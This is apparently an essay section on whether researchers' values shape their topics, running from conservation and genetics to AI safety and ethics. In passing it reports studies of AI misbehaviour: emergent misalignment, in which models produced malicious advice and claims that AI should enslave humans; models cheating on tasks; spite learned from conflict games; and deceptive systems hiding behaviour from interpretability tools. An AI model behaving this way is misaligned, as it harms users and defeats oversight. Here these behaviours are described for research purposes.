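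People could score high on more than one scale, so someone who supported local communities could also value nature for its own sake. According to the University of Leeds' *Conservationists share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019), women and people from Africa and South America tended to prefer people-centred conservation, while men and North Americans tended to prefer the science-led approach. The sample was skewed towards Europe and North America, so the results may understate worldwide support for the people-centred view.

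Luque-Lora, Keane and colleagues (2022) used the same 9,264 responses to look at whether conservationists' values could be predicted by their education, their profession, where they came from and worked, and their experiences in childhood and adulthood. Where values correlate with training, either could have come first.

Nobody appears to have compared these survey scores with what the respondents publish. The survey therefore shows that conservationists disagree about aims, but not that this disagreement affects what they study. Since the scores form a continuous range, any difference in publications is more likely to be a gradual change in emphasis than a split into two literatures. The test would be simple if respondents agreed to link their answers to their publication records. If values affect what researchers study, those with higher people-centred scores should publish more on incomes,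 health and land rights than others with the same degree and kind of employer. If the difference appeared across the whole sample but disappeared among people with the same degree, training would be the better explanation, although values may have influenced the choice of degree.

### Geneticists who changed their own field

Genetics offers better evidence that values changed what scientists did in the laboratory. In 1941, Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson at the University of Edinburgh discovered through experiments with mustard gas that toxic chemicals can cause mutations. For more than two decades, geneticists used such chemicals mainly to study how genes work.

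*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes how a small group of scientists began to warn in the late 1960s that substances in food, cosmetics and medicines might be damaging the genes of millions of people. Damage to eggs or sperm could pass to later generations, and one geneticist spoke of a "genetic emergency". Because many of the people at risk had not yet been born, this was one of the earlier scientific campaigns with an aim close to longtermism.

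The campaigners founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. By 1976 scientists in North America, Europe and Asia had set up eight more societies and four journals, and the field had become known as genetic toxicology. That year Congress passed a law that made mutation tests part of the requirements for new chemicals.

Frickel distinguishes the methods of research on "environmental mutagenesis" from the values that guided its choice of topics. The methods were the same as in older research on chemical mutations, since both exposed organisms to a chemical and studied the genetic changes. But different values guided the choice of chemical. Geneticists had mostly chosen substances that helped them test a theory. Someone worried about public health could use the same bacteria and procedure to test a food preservative instead. This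 made it easier to change topics, much as seismologists could study bombs with the instruments they already used for earthquakes.

Authority also mattered. Many of the leading campaigners were laboratory directors, journal editors or administrators who already controlled money and information. Alexander Hollaender, for example, was the founding director of the Biology Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which became the field's first centre. The campaigners ran workshops, trained toxicologists in genetic methods and lobbied Congress.

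The obvious rival explanation is money. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and scientists at Oak Ridge had good reason to look for work with quicker benefits. The timing of these cuts fits the society's founding, while the legal demand for mutation tests came too late to explain it. Frickel argues that economic and political pressure could not have created the field without an organised movement of scientists. He may be right, but he calls the campaigners' motivation "more or less self-evident" and doesn't try to explain it. A stronger test would compare the campaigners with geneticists who faced the same cuts and did not join.

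Some of the first students had a different motive. According to Frickel, they included young men who had found that graduate training in genetics was a respectable way to avoid being sent to Vietnam. They wanted to survive, but that motive had nothing to do with chemicals. Any other course that kept them out of the army would have served them equally well, so their topic came from the field they happened to enter.

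The campaigners also tended to change their terms to suit their listeners, using "genetic toxicology" with pharmacologists, "environmental mutagenesis" with government science administrators and "mutation research" among themselves. Their choice of words is therefore weak evidence of their values.

The field's original purpose was to protect future generations, but by the 1980s its main purpose was to understand cancer. Researchers could keep much of their equipment and many of their tests, since damage to genes can also start a cancer. By then, Congress had spent years favouring research with direct health benefits, including President Nixon's "war on cancer". Values seem to have mattered most in founding the field, while the interests of funders and patients may have done more to keep it going.

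### Undone science

Before the late 1960s, geneticists had the tools to test everyday chemicals for genetic harm but rarely did so. Most preferred basic research, and toxicologists' standard tests did not detect damage to genes. The sociologists Scott Frickel and David Hess later helped develop the idea of undone science to describe gaps like this, where people want research that nobody carries out. Undone science differs from ordinary ignorance because somebody can already describe the missing study and explain why it matters.

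People outside science can sometimes fill such a gap, as the volunteers who collected baby teeth in St Louis did. It was easier for the geneticists because they could use their own laboratories and persuade colleagues who trusted them.

Undone science makes it harder to test whether values predict what people study. Suppose that 50 conservation researchers most want to study how nature reserves affect local incomes, and another 50 most want to study rare frogs. If funders pay only for frog research, all 100 will publish on frogs, and a comparison of their values with their publications would find no connection because the funders determined the topic. If a new funder offered money for either topic, the 50 who preferred to study incomes would switch, and the publications would then reflect what the researchers want to study.

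Some groups also oppose certain research. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, which would also stop governments from funding its development. Cherry and colleagues note that most of the proposal's signatories come from the Global North, while most of their own respondents from the Global South wanted more research funding. Researchers in the countries with the most at stake often have the least money to study the question, so their priorities may be hard to infer from published work.

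### Three physicists who rejected climate warnings

Values can also set scientists against most of the experts in a field. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied the physicists who founded and led the George C. Marshall Institute, an American think tank that disputed warnings about climate change. They were Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow. (Frederick Seitz is not the Russell Seitz who criticised the theory of nuclear winter.)

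*New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen* (Pielke, 2008) reproduces the summary of Lahsen's study of three physicists. Lahsen suggests that they joined the movement against environmentalism to resist changes in science and society, and to defend their understanding of science, of modern life and of themselves as "a physicist elite". Physicists had enjoyed great prestige in the United States after the Second World War. Environmentalists questioned the benefits of technology, and their growing influence threatened the view of progress that had given these men their standing.

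Lahsen (2013), in *Anatomy of Dissent*, extends the argument to other American climate scientists and traces some of their dissent to particular groups' bad experiences with environmentalism and with the rise of climate modelling. A scientist who built a career on observation or theory may have sound reasons to distrust computer models, and may also resent losing money and status to the people who run them. Training, values and career motives could each lead to the same dissent, so an observer can't easily tell which one produced it.

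Training in physics cannot fully explain the three founders' position, because many physicists with similar training accepted the warnings. Money from ExxonMobil cannot have caused their original position either, because the company began funding the institute in the late 1990s and the founders had been disputing the case for action on climate change since 1989. This makes Lahsen's account more plausible but does not prove it, since she inferred the men's motives from interviews and historical evidence after they had taken sides. A commenter on Pielke's post objected that Nierenberg, who died in 2000, could no longer answer for himself, and asked for the interview transcript.

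The case is also more about a public position than a research agenda. The three men lent their authority to a campaign about other people's findings. Their values do more to explain which conclusions they attacked than what they studied during their careers.

Another reader, Jonathan Gilligan, recalled that in the 1980s Harvey Brooks had proposed testing disputes like this one by asking each side what evidence would convince it that it was wrong. More research can settle the matter if both sides can agree on a standard of proof; otherwise, the dispute is basically political. A physicist who objected only that the climate models were unreliable could have named a prediction that would change his mind if it came true, such as the amount of warming over the next 20 years. That would have been much harder for a physicist who was mainly defending a view of progress.

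## Do AI safety researchers with different motives choose different problems?

AI safety researchers often write publicly about why they do their work, so we have less need to infer their motives from their papers than we did with Karl Pearson or the founders of the Marshall Institute. Surveys have also covered their personalities, moral views and research preferences, but the main surveys included no direct questions about the survival, impartial and career motives. The most useful comparison is between two groups of altruists, one mainly trying to prevent extinction and the other mainly trying to prevent extreme suffering.

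### How people in the field describe their motives

*My attitude towards death* (2022) is a personal essay by a writer who was very afraid of death as a child and learned to suppress the fear. The writer now estimates existential risk this century at 10% or more, and so sees a large overlap between helping humanity's future and helping their own. They are motivated mostly by excitement and interest, but would like to be more frightened, because fear might help with unusual or ambitious projects. This is an unusually direct claim that a motive would change someone's choice of work, but it is a guess about projects the writer has not yet tried.

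Other motives include status, curiosity and duty. One researcher, asked online what got them up in the morning, half-jokingly gave status 50% of the credit, curiosity 45% and the consequences of the work 5%. They then described something closer to duty, saying they had decided to do the research and so ought to get on with it.

Self-interest can also lead people to support work that looks purely altruistic. Another person in the same discussion cared most about s-risks, partly because they thought there might be some form of afterlife in which they would suffer terribly. They saw donating to s-risk groups as a way to lower their own chance of going to "hell".

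Many people may not need to decide whether the survival motive or the impartial one is stronger. One AI safety worker wrote that campaigning against poverty or for animals had helped only others, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would also protect her and the people she loved. If a survey made her choose between the two motives, her answer might not mean much.

### The 2024 surveys

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 18% of these researchers helped lead an alignment organisation and that most were under 30. The company also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work.

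AE Studio recruited nearly all its survey respondents through posts on two websites popular in these communities, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader who started the survey but didn't finish it expected it to attract junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers who responded had funding and about 75% had done alignment research for more than a year. That partly answers the objection, but people with unusual motives may still have been more or less willing than others to take part.

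The moral questions covered traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion than the alignment researchers, who scored higher on liberty. Compassion differs from the impartial motive, though, because a compassionate person can still put their own children ahead of strangers.

Membership of a movement is also a poor measure of motive. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they expected more than 40% of their peers to agree. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one reader pointed out that people may call a small cause "promising" because it has room to grow, even if they would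 prioritize a larger one.

### Personality, patience and gender

AE Studio used a random forest, a model that combines many simple sorting rules, to predict alignment researchers' views from their personality and moral scores. The model did better than chance. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of whether a researcher supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and a self-control score was the most useful for predicting how promising they found research on controlling AI.

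If a third of researchers agree with a statement, a third disagree and a third are neutral, a program that is right 40% of the time does better than chance but is still wrong about most of them. Each question will also have a top-ranked score, even if that score has no real connection with the answer. The liberty result is plausible, since a pause would probably require governments to restrict what people can build, but it concerns a policy rather than anyone's choice of research.

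One result does link a trait to a type of research. AE Studio measured how steeply people discount the future by asking them to choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. The usual formula for such choices is:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

Alignment researchers who were less patient tended to see more promise in theoretical work. Patience was measured by k, the rate at which a person discounts future money. A higher k means less patience, and someone with a k of 0.01 values $100 in 100 days' time at $50 today. The correlation between k and support for theory was 0.19, so differences in patience account for about 3.6% (0.19 squared) of the variation in that support.

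Even that figure is doubtful. With about 125 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.35. AE Studio also compared many traits with many opinions, and testing 30 unrelated pairs would give about a 60% chance of finding at least one correlation this strong by luck. The direction is surprising too, because theory takes a long time to produce results and one might expect patient people to like it more. The company suggests that people who discount the future feel less urgency and so have more time for theory, but the opposite correlation would have been just as easy to explain. Impatience about money is also weak evidence of how much weight someone gives to future generations.

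Women in the alignment survey were slightly less inclined than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI instead of coexisting with it, but the survey included only about a dozen women, and men outnumbered them almost nine to one. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, compared the interests of a larger group, 719 applicants to its programmes for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. Mechanistic interpretability leaned most towards men and AI governance most towards women. Women were also more interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with people and with each other.

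These applicants stated their interests before MATS selected anyone, so its choices can't explain the pattern, but the applicants' earlier training might. MATS noted that about 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men, while about 60% of those in the humanities are women. As with the medical patents, gender is a poor proxy for motive, and nobody asked the applicants what they hoped to achieve.

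### Later surveys asked about beliefs

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) polled 59 people attending a private meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their priorities for the field varied with when they expected there to be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who chose 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who chose a later date leaned substantially towards putting in less.

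The median date was 2033, and people with different motives have less reason to rank projects differently when they expect a catastrophe soon. The survey may therefore have taken place when motives mattered less than usual.

Other answers suggest that respondents wanted more than survival. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state, which most people might survive. On average, respondents also wanted more work on making the future good, beyond ensuring that humanity survives. But inferring people's motives from their priorities is circular if the motives are supposed to explain those priorities. Woolgar objected to the same circularity in histories of science.

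The respondents were also a selected group. One critic thought that most of the guests shared similar views, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Widely read memos had promoted work on human takeovers before the meeting, although an organiser replied that many people probably completed the survey before engaging with them.

Whatever their motives, experts won't choose to work on a problem they have never heard of. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. They may have been calm because they did not know the arguments, or they may never have been worried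 enough to look into them.

### An agenda that began with suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research organisation, aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Like researchers who concentrate on extinction, its staff want to help everyone and take the far future seriously, but they give priority to preventing the worst suffering. Comparing the two groups is therefore the best available test of whether different motives lead to different agendas.

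*CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from the belief that some of the largest s-risks involve agents that cause suffering deliberately. One promising way to prevent this is to design AI systems that cooperate. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the main danger as deliberate cruelty during a conflict between advanced AI systems.

Alignment alone might not remove this danger. Suppose two AI systems that serve their owners faithfully compete for the same resource. The more weight each system gives to its owner's welfare, the more its rival can gain by threatening that owner. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, notes that an AI system that has learned human values could face threats to violate those values as badly as possible, for example by killing people.

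Conflict can break out even if both sides prefer to avoid it. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something. If each does so before it can check what the other has done, their demands add up to 120% and neither can back down. They could promise to give way if their demands clash, but each might expect the other to exploit the promise by demanding more.

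### How a surrogate goal works

The best-known response from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the surrogate goal. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Before any threat arrives, Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

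To put numbers on it, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and the advertisements would cost him $1,000.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | Bob loses $500, Alice loses nothing | Bob loses $500, Alice loses nothing |
| Agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | Bob loses $1,000, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |

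If the agent gives in seven times out of ten and Alice always carries out a threat that fails, Bob's expected loss falls from $650 to $350. Alice does as well as before, so she has no reason to resist the change. Such a change is called a "safe Pareto improvement" because it alters how agents bargain in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. In practice, Bob might make his agent care slightly more about the burned money, so that Alice has a reason to prefer that threat.

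An agent that never gives in to threats would be simpler to build than one with a surrogate goal, but Baumann worries that threateners might punish people for building it by harming something those people really care about. A surrogate goal avoids provoking threateners because it doesn't change their bargaining position.

The idea works only under demanding conditions. Alice has to believe that the agent has the new goal. She must lose about as much by carrying out one threat as the other. The agent must also ignore the surrogate goal when nobody is making threats, or it might spend Bob's money to stop strangers from burning theirs. Baumann's example is a wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, an object so rare that the wish would almost never affect anything else. An agent with a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it or get rid of it, since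 other people can use it to make threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Just explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts. In the first, a model decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrote that threat as the ordinary one, and in the third, it answered the rewritten version. The third prompt did not include the threat to burn money, so the model could not refuse more often on the grounds that burning money would do no real harm.

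The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The experiment does not show whether a real opponent would believe that an agent had a surrogate goal, which is the harder problem outside the laboratory.

### How much did the motive matter?

Other motives have also led people to study cooperation between AI systems. CLR says that anyone who wants to improve the long-term future has reason to make powerful AI more cooperative. It gives the example of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which starts from a concern for human survival. Cooperative AI began as a research programme with much broader aims, from safer driving to preparing for pandemics.

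The particular problems CLR studies within this area are harder to explain without its motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, independently thought of something close to surrogate goals, but concluded that it would fail because an agent might keep replacing one surrogate goal with another. Baumann thought researchers might overcome this difficulty. CLR's researchers and their collaborators kept working on the idea for a decade, while MIRI never made it a central part of its agenda. Yudkowsky and Baumann also disagreed about whether the idea could work, so the difference in motive doesn't fully explain why CLR gave it more attention.

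A clearer sign is that DiGiovanni's agenda plans for a case that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to keep people alive. As a safety measure, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving systems could go on threatening each other with terrible harm. DiGiovanni therefore suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans.

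CLR's experiments show the same influence. Its staff have studied whether training a model in games where one player's gain is the other's loss makes it spiteful, meaning prone to harm others even when that leaves it worse off. The difference between spite and indifference is crucial to someone worried about suffering, because an indifferent system would not hurt people for the sake of it. It matters less to someone worried about extinction, since an indifferent system could still kill everyone.

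Yet much of the other work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would fit easily into a mainstream safety team. CLR's *Research* lists two main agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements and the other on the "personas" that language models adopt. CLR staff helped discover "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to generate malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, in up to half of cases for some models. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

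They then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before using the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction already prompted the model to answer in Spanish, so training put less pressure on it to change its general habits.

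CLR chose this subject because it considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks, but other groups found the results useful for their own reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic did follow-up work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced the bad behaviour that can follow when models learn to cheat on tasks.

### Disagreement about suffering and animals

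Not everyone who gives priority to suffering studies conflict. Researchers at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) share CLR's concern about suffering, but their work includes AI systems' attitudes to animals. They try to make AI systems care about all sentient beings and build tests of whether the systems do.

In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to give their views on AI alignment and separately polled a panel of 14 researchers. Answers were on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers averaged −1.2 on the claim that extra work on s-risks was more important than extra work on existential risks, while the panel averaged +1.2. The panel was more divided on this than on any other question.

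The gap between the two groups is weak evidence about alignment researchers in general, because CaML describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks. A commenter counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, one who worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who was unusually concerned with suffering. These people were likely to rate their own subject as important. The polls also don't show whether their values or their choice of subject came first.

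Readers disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, partly because they differed over what "neglects" means. People who agreed tended to compare the amount of work with the number of animals that suffer, while people who disagreed tended to compare it with how little most of the public thinks about the question. One panel member who disagreed added that the issue was unlikely to matter unless alignment succeeded in general. Someone could hold that view and care about animals as much as anyone at CaML, so two people with the same values could choose different problems because they disagree about what has to come first.

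Readers agreed much more widely that AI companies should train compassion into their systems, with 89% of those who answered in favour. But only 3 of 73 agreed that research on s-risks was making good progress. Respondents complained that it was hard to tell what progress would look like, which could deter people who care a great deal about suffering but need results for their careers.

### Fear of AI and fear of old age

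The wish to stay alive leads people to opposite conclusions about how soon advanced AI should arrive. Someone who expects AI to kill them has reason to want a halt. Researchers at MIRI study how to achieve one, including what features an "off switch" for AI development would need and how governments could enforce a long pause by controlling specialised chips. Someone who expects to die of old age first may want AI sooner so that it can cure ageing. Bostrom's calculations about timing are based on this possibility.

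One writer has suggested that fear of ageing may be a hidden reason for the race to build advanced AI. The theory is that developers accept the risk because they think they have nothing to lose, so curing ageing first would make them more careful. This reasoning holds for a selfish person, who would have much more to lose and less to gain from AI once ageing was cured. But a reader replied that there was no evidence that the wish to cure ageing drives the race, and the writer accepted that the theory was speculation.

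Nobody seems to have counted how many people support either course mainly out of fear for their own lives. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown, but they may have been thinking of their families, humanity or future generations. People who want a halt can also still want the cures, so the two sides may differ mainly about how dangerous AI is and how long they can wait.

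### The same aim by different methods

Researchers who share a goal also disagree about how to reach it. MIRI's early theorists thought safe AI would require new mathematics, because methods that worked on existing systems might fail once AI became much more capable. Most technical researchers now run experiments on current models. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, technical safety organisations have the most staff working on empirical topics, such as aligning language models and preventing users from bypassing the models' safeguards.

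In June 2026, two AI safety workers wrote in a post, *PSA*, that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligence. They later accepted that much of the field, perhaps all of it, was pursuing the same goal less directly. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, and expected many lessons from today's models to apply to more powerful ones. Someone with the same motive who doubted that those lessons would apply would have reason to return to theory.

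Some methods appeal to researchers with different motives. The researchers in AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least about theory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of priorities, opens its chapter on risk assessment with evaluations. CLR and CaML have also chosen to build evaluations, despite their unusual concerns. CLR tests for signs that a model would mishandle a conflict, and CaML tests for a lack of compassion.

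Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because they can make measurable, prestigious progress in them quickly. If so, a career motive would be shaping the whole field's agenda. The survey did not test this, and AE Studio has an interest in the idea because the company favours neglected approaches. Evaluations are also useful to researchers with almost any motive, since knowing what a model will do helps whether they fear extinction, suffering or damage to an employer's reputation. The available jobs may also affect which problems researchers choose.

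The same researchers did not think the field was on course to solve alignment before AGI arrived, so they favoured a method without being confident it would be enough. In CaML's poll two years later, 84% of the readers thought deceptive AI systems could hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. The panel was more evenly split. One member thought the tools could work if developers did not train models too hard against them, while another expected models to keep finding ways to evade inspection and inspectors to keep adapting.

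## Why do AI safety and AI ethics researchers study different harms?

AI safety includes researchers who fear extinction and researchers who fear extreme suffering. They disagree with each other, but the difference between AI safety and AI ethics is larger. AI ethics mostly studies harm that AI systems already do to particular people.

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems in everyday use. Researchers found, for example, that face-analysis software made more mistakes on some groups than on others, and that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. The field's main subjects include discrimination, privacy and accountability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety instead to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues set out problems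 that machine-learning researchers could work on, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its reward.

Critics in AI ethics often say that fear of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers on the safety side complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

### Concern for a particular group

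Some researchers want to protect a group that they belong to or work with. This motive fits none of the three categories used so far, because it favours some people outside the researcher's own family over others. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) states such a concern openly and calls for AI evaluation that is accountable to Black communities. Most of the work took place during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics.

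A researcher who cares most about one group can seem to doubt the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher can spend a career on one of two projects. The first cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. The second corrects a biased medical algorithm and saves 1,000 lives, all in a minority group of 40 million people. A researcher who counts everyone alive equally should choose the first project, but one who counts only the group should choose the second, because the first saves just 40 of its members in expectation.

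If the danger of extinction were a tenth as large, the first project would save only 800 lives, and the impartial researcher too should choose the second. A person who works on medical bias may therefore care most about one group, or may care equally about everyone and doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Only the impartial researcher would change projects if the estimate of the danger went back up.

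### How few researchers link the two fields

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation through co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, with a line between any two who had written one together. Of these lines, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

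Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors carried 58% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few well-connected people who would link any two groups in this network.

About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, so part of the distance between the two groups may arise because ethics researchers are loosely connected to one another.

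Some of the separation between the two fields also comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the keywords in their papers, so writing a safety paper together makes both coauthors more likely to count as safety researchers. Half of the people in the network had keywords from both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety and ethics researchers rarely read and answer each other's work, which they could do without writing papers together. They compared 1,775 papers from the two largest ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to assess how much each paper dealt with the other field, and checked a sample of the results.

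The study found no substantial engagement between the two fields in 95.4% of the papers. Another 72 papers placed the fields' concerns side by side without discussing the disagreements, 59 tried to connect their problems, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach, but only 1.5% of them did. The papers that did engage often concerned whose values an AI system should follow. About a fifth of the papers that did not engage covered making models robust against attack, but none of the 59 that tried to connect the fields did.

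### What each field publishes

To compare the content of the two fields, Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. The table shows how the two fields differ in their methods and the harms they mention.

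| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examine a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Even in ethics, only about one paper in ten studies people. The last row also exaggerates the contrast, because Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore be counted among the 89% of safety papers that mention no harm to people.

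Surprisingly, only 28 safety papers dealt with catastrophe-related topics: scheming by AI systems, ways to control untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The study left out preprints and reports, which safety researchers often publish instead of conference papers. Some safety researchers may also see interpretability as the best protection against catastrophe. But someone who just wants a more reliable product could write the same interpretability paper, so a paper's subject is poor evidence of its author's motive.

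Silva and Oduro draw a stronger conclusion from their counts, using the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. In their view, AI safety makes the same mistake, and whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several studies found that safety measures such as filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem.

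The counts fit this view, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Researchers may define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, which would leave out most discrimination, whoever suffered it. Since most safety abstracts mention no harm to any social group, the counts cannot show that the field treats harm to Black people differently from equally severe harm to others.

### What should count as AI safety?

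These findings depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. Their method agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. It moved most of the other safety papers to the reliability of ordinary systems or to general machine learning. Silva and Oduro chose the narrower definition of safety because AI companies use it in their safety policies.

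Extinction looks like a minor concern when AI safety is defined broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the pair who studied engagement between the fields, examined 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. However, the search used words such as "robust", stopped in November 2023 and left out most preprints. The review shows that people can do a great deal of safety research without fearing extinction, but it gives little evidence of how many safety researchers do fear it.

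Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers often describe the field as preventing harm from AI systems, which would include bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. In practice, they say, many researchers treat these subjects as marginal and concentrate on catastrophes that future systems might cause. For example, the 2021 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors defines the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where long-tail risks are roughly the catastrophic ones.

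The two philosophers want researchers to apply the broad definition. They think it better explains why existing research belongs together. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They also think a narrow definition makes the field less effective, because it automatically gives low priority to other ways of reducing harm. Under the broad definition, people would rank every project by how much harm it was likely to prevent. Companies would no longer have separate ethics and safety teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm would publish in the same places.

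One worry is that work on catastrophes would be neglected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is would also disagree about whether that work should come first.

In Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), Yudkowsky says that "having AIs not kill everyone" and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects that need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. The two projects also need different evidence and probably different experts. An auditor can compare a bank's lending decisions with records of who repaid their loans, but nobody can test a safeguard against extinction by waiting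 to see whether it fails. Albergotti adds that political fights over bias could weaken support for work on dangers such as biological weapons.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more cooperation on shared problems, but they also see a benefit in some separation, because independent groups can pursue different lines of inquiry. This supports having two specialities, each with its own methods, but it doesn't show that catastrophes deserve priority or how much money and attention each speciality should get.

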